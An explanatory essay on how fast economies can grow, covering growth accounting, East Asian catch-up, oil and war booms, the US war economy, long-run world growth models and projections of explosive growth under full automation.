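# How Fast Economies and Industries Can Grow: The Historical Record and the Limits

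## Growth rates, doubling times and three kinds of upper bound

Economic growth is the increase in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. In the richest countries it has been slow and remarkably steady. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, puts average US growth per person at 2.03% a year between 1870 and 2007. Some poorer countries have grown much faster while they adopted the methods of richer ones, the fastest at close to 10% a year for decades. Some estimates for a hypothetical economy in which machines do all the work exceed 50% a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts based on US industrial statistics, estimates about 80% a year, which would double output in 14 months.

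Forecasts of how artificial intelligence will affect growth differ just as widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several published scenarios. In the most modest, AI adds 0.12 percentage points a year to a world growth rate of 2.07%. In the most dramatic, growth reaches 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about what machines will be able to do. But some of the disagreement arises because people quote rates on different scales and for different quantities, and mean different things when they call a rate impossible.

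### Rates and doubling times

Real gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year, after a correction for inflation. "Final" means that a loaf of bread counts and the flour in it does not count again. Where output Y grows at a constant continuous rate g, its level after t years is

Y(t) = Y(0) × e^(gt)

A quantity that grows continuously at a rate g per year rises by e^g − 1 over a year and doubles in 0.693/g years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

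| Rise in one year | Continuous rate (per year) | Doubling time | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 7% | 0.068 | 10.2 years | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.095 | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 30% | 0.262 | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 80% | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 365 |

At 2% a year, the continuous growth rate and the annual percentage rise are almost equal, so everyday discussion can ignore the distinction. It matters at high rates. Someone who mistakes a continuous rate of 0.59 per year for a 59% annual rise will expect a doubling in 18 months instead of 14.

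The American 2% growth rate is also per person. Total output grows faster whenever the population grows, so a comparison between countries has to use the same measure for each.

### What is growing

A company's revenue is a poor guide to its contribution to GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, separates an industry's gross output, which is roughly its sales, from its value added, which is gross output minus the goods and services the industry used up. GDP is the sum of value added across all industries. An assembler that buys $90 of parts and sells the finished machine for $100 adds $10. If it doubles its sales on the same terms, it adds $20, and if it won the new customers from a rival, GDP may not change at all. Sales across the whole economy are nearly twice GDP, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Measuring Gross Output* (2014), because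 the same steel is counted in the sales of the mill, the parts maker and the car company.

The tonnage of goods produced can also grow at a different rate from GDP. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, explains that real GDP growth is an average of the growth of each good, weighted by the good's share of spending. Suppose machinery takes 10% of spending and its quantity rises by 80% in a year, while everything else rises by 2%. GDP then grows by 9.8%. If machinery becomes so cheap that its share of spending falls to 1%, the same 80% rise lifts total growth to only 2.8%. New products also add little to GDP growth at first, because even if their sales grow tenfold, they start from a very small share of spending. *Exponential GDP growth from linear growth in variety* sets out a toy model, which it credits to Trammell, in which most measured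 growth comes from products in the middle of their lives, when their sales are already large but have not yet met all the demand.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates yearly doublings of physical output and does not convert them into GDP, because he expects full automation to upend the prices on which any conversion relies. This choice is reasonable, but it means that his figure is not directly comparable to the familiar 2% growth in GDP. Physical output and GDP would grow at the same rate if every industry grew equally fast and no new goods appeared, because the price weights used to calculate GDP would then make no difference. The two rates diverge when some industries grow faster than others, or when people start buying goods that did not exist before.

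### Why labour holds growth down

Economists trace growth to its sources with an identity that goes back to the economist Robert Solow in 1957. Let output depend on the capital stock K (the buildings, machines and infrastructure used in production), on labour L, and on productivity A, which covers everything else:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

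growth of Y = α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L + growth of A

Here α is capital's share of income, about one third in rich countries, and 1 − α is labour's share. Statisticians cannot observe productivity growth directly, so they calculate it as what remains of output growth after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour.

In a worked example from a Macmillan textbook, output and capital both grow at 3% a year and labour grows at 1%. With a capital share of 0.33, capital contributes 0.99 percentage points and labour 0.67, which leaves 1.34 for productivity. The actual American figures are similar. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that output in private business outside farming grew 2.9% a year between 1987 and 2025, while capital input grew 3.4%, labour input 1.4% and productivity 0.9%.

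Suppose that capital in the textbook economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.30 a year, while labour and productivity grow as before. Output growth rises from 3% to only about 12%, because labour has two thirds of the weight in the sum. Even that rate could not last. By Jones's figures, total physical capital in the United States is worth about three times yearly GDP. At that ratio, capital growth of 0.30 would take 90% of output, before replacing any worn-out machines. That share would pass 100% within the year, because capital would be growing faster than output.

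In the long run, then, capital can grow no faster than the output from which people build it. Setting the two growth rates equal in the identity gives

long-run growth of Y = growth of L + (growth of A) / (1 − α)

which for the example is 1 + 1.34/0.67, or 3% again. Investment has dropped out of the formula. It can make an economy richer, but it cannot permanently raise the growth rate while the number of workers creeps upward by 1% a year. If anything this is generous to capital. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, cite evidence that machines and workers are at present no easier to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, and perhaps harder, in which case extra machines without extra workers add even less.

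The number of people also limits the productivity term. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, argues that in the long run living standards rise only as fast as the number of people worldwide who are searching for new ideas. A frontier economy, which already uses the most productive methods known, depends on those ideas to raise its productivity further. A poorer economy can adopt methods and equipment already in use elsewhere, and this catch-up growth can be much faster while the gap lasts. It also relies more on adding capital and labour. In the growth accounts that CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale* compares, these explain a larger share of South Korea's growth than of America's.

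### Full automation and explosive growth

Full automation is a hypothetical state in which machines can do every production task that people now do. It matters for growth because the economy can then manufacture workers, so labour can grow as fast as capital. In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek consider, the growth rate depends on how many machines a machine can build in a year and how much of its output the economy reinvests. Output then compounds without any new inventions.

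They also work through a more cautious case, in which natural resources stay fixed and earn 5% of income, and automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95%. With the textbook's productivity growth of 1.34% and a constant human workforce, the long-run growth rate before automation is 1.34/0.67, or 2%. Afterwards it is 1.34/0.05, or about 27% compounded continuously, which is just over 30% a year. The formula gives the rate that such an economy eventually approaches. Labour would no longer limit growth, but the economy could still take decades to reach that rate if it reinvested little, or if its machines took many years to produce their own value in new machines.

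Explosive growth means growth of world output of at least 30% a year. Davidson (2021) uses this threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses it too, and describes it as ten times the growth rate typical of today's frontier economies. Because the definition concerns only the speed of growth, a steady 30% qualifies, but an acceleration from 2% to 5% does not. Nor does 30% growth in a single country or company while the rest of the world grows at its usual rate.

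### Three meanings of an upper bound

A claim that growth cannot exceed some rate may be based on how fast economies have grown so far, what known production methods allow, or what the laws of physics allow. These limits rest on different evidence, but people often present one kind as another.

The usual evidence for the physical maximum comes from biology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites duckweeds, a family of floating plants that can double their mass in less than 48 hours, and the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*, which has a reported doubling time of under ten minutes. These organisms show that matter can copy itself far faster than any economy has grown, though the maximum may be higher still. They are an imperfect guide to industry, because a bacterium in a nutrient broth only has to make more bacteria, while an economy has to make many different things that help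 produce one another, such as cement kilns, transformers and ships.

Physics also limits how large an economy can get, not only how fast it can grow. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If energy use rose in step with output, output could double about twelve times before reaching that rate. This would take some 430 years at 2% growth a year and about 14 years at a growth rate of 0.59 per year. Such a limit determines how long fast growth can last but has little effect on whether it can begin.

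A farm illustrates the maximum for given methods. If each sack of seed grain yields ten sacks at harvest, the crop cannot expand more than tenfold in a season, even if the farmer eats none of it. The mathematician John von Neumann extended this reasoning to an economy of many goods. His model, as *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* presents it, fixes the proportions of inputs and outputs in each process but lets the scale of each process vary. It then finds the highest constant growth rate at which each period's output still covers the next period's inputs.

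*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a maximum of this kind, 0.59 per year. The estimate is based on official surveys of what American industries buy and what equipment they hold, adjusted for robots, computing, costlier mining and energy, and construction delays. It also assumes full automation, plants staffed around the clock, and the reinvestment of all output; an illustrative allowance for consumption lowers the rate to 0.32. The survey data describe real factories, but nobody has ever run an economy this way. A bound of this type also changes whenever production methods change. A later part of the series allows changes such as cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and the cheapest production recipes of earlier decades, which raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The 0.59 figure is therefore an upper bound for an economy with fixed technology,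 and its author presents it as a conservative lower bound for one whose technology improves.

The observed maximum has the firmest evidence, because the growth happened, but it is the weakest guide to what is possible. It shows only that growth can be at least that fast. Davidson points out that world output grew by about 0.3% a year around 1400 and about 3% a year shortly after 1900. Both rates were higher than any before them, so treating the existing record as a ceiling would have been wrong both times. Every economy in the record also relied on human workers, whose numbers grew slowly, so we cannot tell from the record how fast an economy would grow without that constraint.

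The historical record is still useful because real economies have met every obstacle to growth, including those that no input-output table lists, such as disputed land, slow permits, parts that fail and people who take years to change how they work. A calculated maximum includes only the obstacles that its author thought of. Davidson put the chance that some such bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than a half, but added that he had spent very little time on the question. The observed range remains the best guide available for an economy that still depends on human labour. For a fully automated economy, it is evidence about the obstacles that would survive automation, and how much it counts depends on how many of the past obstacles came from a shortage of workers.

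## The fastest-growing national economies

Poor countries catching up with richer ones hold the records for sustained growth. In 2008 the Commission on Growth and Development, a panel led by the economist Michael Spence, studied the thirteen economies that had averaged at least 7% growth a year for 25 years or longer since the Second World War. The Bretton Woods Project's *Everything old is new again* lists them as Botswana, Brazil, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia, Malta, Oman, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand. An economy that grows by 7% a year for 25 years ends up more than five times its original size.

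Growth was even faster in the best decades. According to the World Bank, total output grew by about 10% a year in Japan during the 1960s, and by about 11% a year in Singapore from 1965 to 1974, South Korea from 1969 to 1978 and China from 2002 to 2011. At 11% a year, output almost triples in a decade. Growth of 11% a year is equivalent to a continuous rate of 0.104 per year, less than a fifth of the 0.59 that *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates for a fully automated economy.

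The Commission thought the thirteen had five things in common: they made use of the world economy, kept their finances stable, saved and invested a great deal, let markets allocate resources, and had capable governments. But it had studied only the successes, and other countries may have had the same features and grown slowly. The Commission conceded that it did not know what conditions were sufficient for growth. William Easterly, an economist at New York University, thought it should have gone further and given up on expert recipes for growth altogether.

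The sources of this growth are easier to identify than the policies that caused it. One source was borrowed technology. When South Korea opened its first large integrated steelworks in 1973, its engineers used Japanese equipment and advice, which spared them the decades of trial and error behind both. Another was investment, which rose in Singapore from 11% of GDP in 1960 to 47% in 1984. The third was the movement of workers out of farming. An extra worker on a crowded family farm may add very little to the harvest, so a worker who leaves for a factory can raise national output even if nobody in either place learns to work better.

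### Growth accounting in East Asia

In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1994), the economist Alwyn Young used growth accounting to estimate how much capital, labour and productivity each contributed to output growth in four of the thirteen economies. His growth rates are logarithmic, so they are continuous rates in the sense used here. They cover 1966 to 1990, or 1966 to 1991 for Hong Kong.

| | Hong Kong | Singapore | South Korea | Taiwan |
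|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per person (% a year) | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Growth of output per worker (% a year) | 4.7 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| The same, outside farming (% a year) | no data | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Share of population in work, first and last year | 38%, 49% | 27%, 51% | 27%, 36% | 28%, 37% |
| Share of workers with secondary schooling, first and last year | 27%, 71% | 16%, 66% | 27%, 75% | 26%, 68% |

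The first row shows exceptionally fast growth. Sarel (1995) calculated in *Growth in East Asia* that the average Korean in 1990 was 638% richer than his parents had been in 1960, while the average resident of a non-Asian country was 72% richer. Young argued that most of this growth had ordinary causes on an unusual scale.

Singapore's output per person grew by 6.6% a year, but the share of the population in work almost doubled as birth rates fell and many more women took jobs. That accounts for 2.6 percentage points of the growth and leaves 4.0% for output per worker. Young estimated that rising education added about 1% a year to the effective supply of labour in each of the four economies, which brings Singapore's figure down to roughly 3%. Each worker also had far more buildings and machinery to work with, and allowing for this leaves almost no growth to attribute to productivity.

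In South Korea and Taiwan, the move out of farming mattered more. Excluding agriculture lowers annual growth in output per worker by 0.7 percentage points in South Korea and 0.6 in Taiwan. The effect was largest in Taiwan in the 1970s, at 2.2 points. Over the whole period, South Korean factory output grew by 14.1% a year and factory employment by 6.3%, so output per factory worker grew by 7.8% a year.

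Young concluded that productivity in the four economies had grown at rates that several rich and Latin American countries had matched over equally long periods. The journal version, *The tyranny of numbers* (Young, 1995), likewise gives the fundamental role to the accumulation of capital and labour. It estimates that productivity grew around 2% a year in Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan, and 0.2% in Singapore. Young's earlier comparison of Hong Kong and Singapore had similarly found that capital and labour grew considerably faster in Singapore, while productivity contributed substantially to growth in Hong Kong.

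### The dispute over Young's figures

Many people objected to the Singapore result, including the government of Singapore, which had supplied Young with unpublished data and, by his account, rejected all his conclusions. Some critics questioned the quality of the statistics, a concern Young shared. He found that Singapore's 1989 labour force survey had missed so many people that the census a year later counted 20% more workers, and he discarded the published inventory figures because he considered most of them invented or nearly so. He also tested how much his results depended on his guess at the capital stock in the earliest years. Setting it to zero or doubling it changed average productivity growth by no more than 0.2 percentage points a year in three of the economies and by up to 0.4 in South Korea.

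That check covers the starting stock of capital but not whether the national accounts recorded later investment correctly. The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh tested this in 2002 by looking at prices instead of quantities. If Singapore had accumulated capital as fast as its accounts show, with no gain in productivity, the return on capital should have fallen steeply. Hsieh found that returns held roughly steady while wages rose, which implies productivity growth of around 2% a year. Young's near-zero figure therefore looks doubtful for Singapore, though Hsieh's estimates for South Korea were close to Young's.

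Even if everybody agreed on the data, it would still be hard to separate the effects of investment from those of technology. Growth accounting attributes the output from Korean firms' new machines to capital, but firms may have bought the machines because newly borrowed methods had made them profitable. In that case, technology was the underlying cause of some of the growth attributed to investment. Because growth accounting measures what grew alongside output, it cannot show what would have happened if firms had invested the same sums in old methods.

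### Why each source runs out

The dispute matters less than it might seem for how long such growth can last, because none of the sources of growth can continue at the same pace indefinitely. Singapore's working share of the population grew by 2.6% a year. At that pace, it would have risen from 51% in 1990 to 100% in about 26 years, which would require even infants and pensioners to work. Similarly, once three quarters of workers have attended secondary school, that share cannot triple again, though people can still study for longer or learn more in school. The gain from moving people off farms also shrinks as fewer are left to move.

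Investment runs out in a less obvious way. The growth of the capital stock is

growth of capital = (investment as a share of GDP) / (capital stock as a multiple of GDP) − wear and tear

If a country invests 40% of its GDP and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, its capital grows by 35% a year when that capital is worth one year's GDP. The growth rate falls to about 8% when capital reaches three years' GDP, and to zero at eight years' GDP, when all the investment goes to replacing worn-out capital. Raising the investment share speeds up growth again for a while, but the share cannot keep rising. South Korea's rose from around 5% in the early 1950s to nearly 40% in 1991, and another eightfold increase is arithmetically impossible. Taiwan's peaked at 27% in 1975 before settling at about 20%.

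A country can grow by borrowing technology only until it reaches the technological frontier. Full automation would remove the limits on labor force participation, schooling and migration from farms, because these apply only to human workers. Growth would still depend on how much a country invests and how much output that investment adds.

### How long fast growth lasts

Economists who study growth across many countries find that fast growth usually ends fairly soon. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, tested how well a country's growth in one decade predicts its growth in the next. They took national data on output per person from the Penn World Table, a standard international database, and used as many as 142 countries. They left out countries with less than 25 years of data, as well as Equatorial Guinea, whose tiny population and oil boom would have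 distorted the results. They then estimated equations of the form

growth in the next decade = a + b × (growth in the last decade) + c × ln(income per person at the start)

The coefficient b measures how much of the difference in growth between two countries persists, on average, into the next period, from none of it at 0 to all of it at 1. Pritchett and Summers estimated b at 0.20 to 0.33 when they predicted growth in the 2000s from growth in the 1990s, depending on whether they included the income term. If b is 0.3, a country growing at 8% and one growing at 2% would on average be less than two points apart a decade later. Simple comparisons of adjacent decades back to the 1950s gave values of 0.2 to 0.4. Past growth alone explained only 6% to 13% of the variation in growth between countries.

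The finding held under several variations. Growth was more persistent in countries growing faster than the mean than in those growing more slowly, with average coefficients of 0.44 and 0.07 respectively. It was slightly less persistent in large countries than in small ones, which is evidence against the idea that China's size would protect it from a slowdown.

Rich countries' growth is so easy to predict that they can look like an exception to regression toward the average. Pritchett and Summers project Danish income from 1910 to 2010 using the growth rate of the years around 1910, and their result is within about 1% of the actual figure. They explain that Denmark had been growing at 1.9% a year, which was already close to the world average, so its growth rate had little room to fall toward that average.

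They also looked at episodes of very fast growth, which they defined as more than 6% a year per person. Up to 2010 there had been 28. The longest runs, and the fastest ones in Japan and Singapore, were these:

| Economy | Years | Growth per person (% a year) | In the following episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–1970 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 1968–1980 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| South Korea | 1962–1982 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
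| South Korea | 1982–1991 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Taiwan | 1962–1994 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| China | 1977–1991 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| China | 1991–2010 | 8.6 | still under way |

The median episode lasted nine years, but the method required episodes to last at least eight years, and seven of the 28 were still in progress when the data ended. Growth slowed after 19 of the 21 completed episodes, with South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991 the only exceptions. After a typical episode, growth fell to 2.1%, about the world average. China's 33 years above 6% were the longest run in the data, just ahead of Taiwan's 32 and South Korea's 29.

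Rapid growth was itself the best predictor of a sharp slowdown. Pritchett and Summers estimated that a country at China's income level had a 4.5% chance of being at or near such a slowdown in a given year if it grew at an average rate, and a 14.4% chance if it grew as fast as China. Raising the country's income to the level where these slowdowns were most common, the supposed "middle-income trap", added little more than a percentage point in either case.

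For China, their equation gave growth per person of 5.0% a year from 2013 to 2023 and 3.3% in the decade after. Continuing the previous trend would have meant 9.7%. According to current official figures, growth in the first decade was about 5.6% a year. The only information about China in the equation was its income and recent growth, yet the forecast was off by about 0.6 percentage points, while extrapolation was off by about four. Some economists think official statistics overstate Chinese growth, and if they are right, the forecast may have been even closer.

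Pritchett and Summers's forecast did less well over shorter periods. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had forecast growth of 6.5% a year for 2014 to 2018, which was almost exactly what happened. Their forecast for the second decade has also done poorly so far, since China reported growth of about 5% in both 2024 and 2025. They also warned of a sudden stop like Brazil's in 1980, when growth per person fell from 5.2% a year to almost zero for 22 years, but China has not had one.

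### Oil

National output can grow far faster than 10% a year for one or a few years. The CIA's *Country Comparisons* ranks 220 economies by their latest annual growth rate, and only three exceed 12%: Macao at 80.5% and Guyana at 33.0%, both in 2023, and the Falkland Islands at 25.5% in 2015. The IMF (2023) reported that Guyana grew by 62.3% in 2022, the highest rate in the world. Its growth averaged 47% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to the IMF (2025). At that pace an economy doubles in less than two years. Economists call growth of the whole world economy explosive at rates well below this.

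Guyana, a country of about a million people, began pumping oil at the end of 2019, and by late 2023 its economy had tripled in size. Foreign companies produce the oil from floating vessels, each of which is a complete oil plant and adds a large fixed amount of output. Guyana's Ministry of Finance, in its *Budget Speech 2026*, reports 2025 production for four vessels, which together averaged about 830,000 barrels a day. The oldest, the *Liza Destiny*, averaged about 134,000 and the next, the *Liza Unity*, about 250,000. Adding a vessel with the *Unity*'s output to the *Destiny* alone nearly triples oil production, but adding one to all four would raise it by only 30%.

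Growth has slowed for this reason, though unevenly. It was 43.8% in 2024 and 19.3% in 2025, according to IMF figures cited by Guyana's Department of Public Information in *Guyana set to remain Caribbean's fastest-growing economy* (2026). A new vessel, the *One Guyana*, started up in August 2025 and brought another surge. The economy grew 33.3% in the first half of 2026, and the government forecast 20.8% for the full year, according to CBC Barbados's *Guyana registers strong economic growth in the first half of 2026*. In October the IMF forecast 22.3% and the World Bank 23.7%, according to ABC Color's *La economía de Guyana continúa expandiéndose* (2026).

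Guyana imported the machinery behind this growth. Its imports of capital goods doubled to $5.8 billion in 2025, largely because the *One Guyana*, built in foreign shipyards, arrived that year. A small country can expand this fast because industry elsewhere supplies its equipment and buys its oil, but the world as a whole has nowhere to import from. Guyana's growth is therefore poor evidence of how fast an economy can reproduce its own capital, though it does show that an economy can absorb a lot of new equipment within a few years when outside specialists install and run it.

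Guyana's non-oil economy, which makes a better comparison, grew by 14.3% in 2025, with construction up 31%. Oil money pays for much of that construction, so this growth is not independent of oil, but it is still faster than Japan or China grew in their best decades.

Real GDP also differs from income. Guyana exported 15.8% more oil by volume in 2025, which raised its real GDP, but the price fell by 14.5% and the country earned 1.1% less from crude than the year before.

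Equatorial Guinea had an even steeper boom after the Zafiro offshore field began production in 1996. According to the World Bank, GDP grew about 67% that year and about 150% in 1997, one of the highest annual rates in its records. The country had only a few hundred thousand people and almost no industry, so a single field could more than double GDP. Growth that fast could not happen again once oil made up most of the economy, and GDP shrank for most of the 2010s as the fields declined.

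Natural resources have sometimes supported fast growth for longer. Werker (2012) listed countries whose total output grew by an average of at least 10% a year over eight years, enough to more than double it. Chad made the list because of oil, and Angola and Azerbaijan because of oil and recovery from war. Botswana's fast growth lasted from 1963 to 1991 and came from diamonds and, in Werker's view, from building effective institutions.

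### Recovery from closure and war

Macao's record growth in 2023 came from reopening. The city depends on casinos and tourism, and the pandemic kept visitors away. Output per person fell 54.6% in a single year, according to World Bank data in IndexMundi's *GDP per capita growth (annual %)*. When visitors returned, the hotels and casinos were still there to serve them. Global Finance, a trade magazine, treats the surge as a one-off rebound and therefore leaves Macao out of its comparison with Guyana.

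Percentage growth rates exaggerate recoveries of this kind because they are measured from the collapsed level. An economy that loses 55% of its output has to grow by about 120% to return to where it was. If it grew by 80%, its output would still be 19% below the earlier level.

Libya's economy grew by about 87% in 2012, when its oil wells reopened after the fighting in its civil war had subsided. The war had stopped most oil exports in 2011 and cut output by about half. These are the World Bank's current figures. Other official estimates show a deeper fall and growth of more than 100%, because nobody could measure the economy well in either year. By the World Bank's figures, output in 2012 was still about 7% below its 2010 level. Output recovered quickly because the wells, pipelines and export terminals had mostly survived and workers had only to restart them, so a country can repeat this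 kind of growth only after another collapse.

Reconstruction after the Second World War took longer, because people had to replace much of what the war had destroyed. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that German output fell to about a third of its 1944 level by 1946, then grew by 17% to 19% each year from 1948 to 1950. West Germany's official series begins in 1950, so it misses the fastest growth. It shows growth averaging about 8% a year during the 1950s and peaking at about 12% in 1955.

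In western Germany after the war, output had fallen much further than the stock of factories. Much of the machinery had survived the bombing, but plants stood idle because they lacked coal, the railways had broken down, and firms hoarded goods rather than sell them for a nearly worthless currency. Repairing a bridge could bring a whole district back into production, and the repair cost far less than the restored output was worth. The currency reform of June 1948 brought hoarded goods onto the market almost immediately. Millions of people expelled from eastern Europe, and later refugees from East Germany, then supplied workers as the older reserves ran down.

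Maddison estimates that Japan's output roughly halved between 1944 and 1945 and did not regain its wartime peak until the 1950s. Growth averaged about 9% a year over the first decade of peace. Recovery cannot fully explain Japan's rapid growth, because the episode that Pritchett and Summers date from 1959, with growth of 9.0% a year per person, began after the country had passed its old peak. By then Japanese firms were investing heavily in methods that American and European firms already used. Reconstruction helped by leaving Japan with a skilled workforce and experienced companies that were still much poorer than their American counterparts. But catch-up kept growth high through the 1960s. It ended in a slowdown, as it usually does, and growth per person fell to 3.4% a year after 1970.

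### The United States, 1940–1944

The American war economy is the most useful of these short episodes because the United States was already a frontier economy and had no rebuilding to do. Its national accounts show real GDP growth of 17.7% in 1941, 18.9% in 1942, 17.0% in 1943 and about 8% in 1944. Output rose by about 77% over the four years, a continuous growth rate of about 0.14 per year.

War industries grew many times faster. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, a sixteenfold increase, equivalent to doubling every year. The total weight of aircraft built grew even faster, because the later aircraft included thousands of heavy bombers. Shipyards completed the first Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, at the end of 1941. They delivered more than 500 in 1942 and more than 1,200 in 1943, and cut the typical building time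 from about eight months to six weeks.

Much of the overall growth came from resources that the Depression had left idle. Unemployment fell from 14.6% in 1940 to 1.2% in 1944, and women, students and retired people also took jobs. Civilian employment rose from about 47.5 million to 54 million while the armed forces grew from about half a million to more than 11 million. The total number of people at work or in uniform therefore increased by roughly 36%, or nearly 8% a year, continuously compounded. Growth accounting usually gives labour a weight of two thirds, so this increase explains about five of the fourteen percentage points of annual growth. Longer hours explain some more, as the average working week in manufacturing rose from about 38 hours to about 45. Many factories that had stood empty or run one shift began running two or three, so the country also got more out of its existing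 machinery. The government paid for most of the new war plants.

By 1944 almost all of this slack was gone, and growth had already fallen by half. As in Singapore, the economy had drawn in people who were not working, but it used up this reserve in four years instead of 24.

The aircraft industry could keep doubling for so long because other industries gave up steel, machine tools and workers to it. The clearest example is the car industry, which made almost 3.8 million passenger cars in 1941, stopped civilian production in February 1942, and made 139 cars in 1943, while its plants produced tanks, engines and bombers. Private investment fell by more than half between 1941 and 1943, and the government rationed petrol, tyres, meat, sugar and shoes.

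Defence took about 2% of US GDP in 1940 and more than 40% in 1944. A rough calculation from these shares suggests that non-defence output was about the same in both years, so the whole increase went to the war. That estimate depends on how military goods are valued. The government was their only buyer and set the terms of its contracts, and the economic historian Robert Higgs has argued that official figures for wartime output therefore mean little. He has also argued that ordinary Americans lived worse during the war than the consumption statistics imply. When the orders stopped, measured GDP fell by 1% in 1945 and by more than 11% in 1946, although people could buy cars again by then.

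## How world growth has accelerated over ten thousand years

While some countries set growth records over the past century, the world economy grew by only a few per cent a year, which is still very fast by historical standards. On the usual estimates, world output took more than 200,000 years to double when people lived by foraging, and about 900 years once they farmed. It doubled again between 2000 and 2019. The growth rates of the foraging and farming eras did not limit the growth that followed. Economists disagree about whether growth sped up steadily or in a few jumps, and the answer affects what we can infer from history about another speed-up.

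### Doubling times since the Stone Age

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so economists reconstruct it from population estimates. DeLong (1998) multiplied population by a guess at output per person to produce a series that begins in one million BC. For early dates he based this guess on population growth, because people near subsistence tend to raise more children when they have more to eat.

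In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) fitted two curves to most of this series. One adds together four quantities that each grow at their own constant rate. The other, which he prefers, combines three such quantities and allows the change from one to the next to be sudden or gradual. The table shows the doubling times from both curves, along with doubling times for population calculated from figures that Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, took from earlier scholars.

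| Period | World output, four-term curve | World output, three-term curve | World population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | at least 95,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 1,900 years before AD 1, then 950 years until 1600 |
| Industry | 58 years from 1730, 15 years from 1903 | 6.3 years | 37 years (1950–1990) |

The three-term curve eventually approaches a doubling time of 6.3 years, shown in the last row. That is growth of almost 12% a year, which the world economy has never reached.

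The foraging figures are the least certain. Hanson's series starts from about ten thousand people two million years ago, a number inferred from genetic evidence. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that such evidence concerns the breeding population from which modern people descend, and many other people may have been alive. For later dates, he cites error margins of ±25% for 1700, ±75% for AD 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC. Errors of that size are too small to explain the difference between doubling times of 900 years and 19 years, but they can easily change the estimates of how growth sped up in between.

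### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration with a feedback loop. More output feeds more people, more people have more ideas, and more ideas raise output. The loop works because inventing something takes the same effort however many people use it. Someone had to invent the plough only once, for example, even though a thousand farmers need a thousand ploughs.

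In Kremer's simplest model, output Y depends on technology A and population P, while the amount of land is fixed. If land has a weight of one third, which he considers generous, then

Y = A × P^(2/3)

Output per person is A/P^(1/3), so it falls as more people crowd onto the same land. Kremer assumes that population grows until output per person is back at subsistence. A 1% improvement in technology therefore supports about 3% more people:

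growth of P = 3 × growth of A

He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something. Technology then improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, where c is the research productivity of one person:

growth of A = c × P

Putting the two together gives

growth of P = 3c × P

A larger population therefore grows faster. Output per person keeps returning to subsistence, so total output grows at the same rate as population and also grows faster as it gets larger. In Kremer's data, which run from one million BC to 1990, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

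### Why the equation reaches infinity

A more general version of the equation, which Roodman uses as his starting point, is

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

Here s is a constant and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant. If B is 1, as in Kremer's simple model, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years.

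The same thing happens for any B above zero. Writing the equation as dY/dt = s × Y^(1+B) and differentiating Y^(−B) gives

d(Y^(−B))/dt = −B × Y^(−B−1) × dY/dt = −sB

So Y^(−B) falls in a straight line. It must reach zero at some date, and at that date Y is infinite. The time remaining is

1 / (B × current growth rate)

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses DeLong's series to estimate how much the growth rate of world output rises as output itself rises. It finds that when output rises by 1%, the growth rate rises by B%, with B between about 0.5 and 0.75. If B stayed at 0.5, output would become infinite 200 years after growth reached 1% a year.

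In 1960, three electrical engineers, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve of this kind to world population and predicted, presumably in jest, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population on that date will be a little over 8 billion. Roodman takes an infinity in the equation as a sign that the model has left something out, such as the finite flow of energy from the sun. When he added a natural resource that production uses up, simulated output accelerated and then collapsed.

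### Hanson's separate periods

Hanson thinks the same history is better described as a sequence of separate growth modes, periods in which output grows at a roughly constant rate. A faster-growing activity starts inside the old economy, at first too small to affect total output, and eventually outgrows everything else. Farming communities, for example, seem to have grown for several thousand years before farming came to dominate world output around 5000 BC. One explanation he considers is that a faster mode only becomes possible once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

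His curves miss the data by less than 2% on average, compared with 10% for the best curve based on steady acceleration, which reached infinity in 2004. His curves also have more adjustable numbers, so some of the improvement in fit is to be expected.

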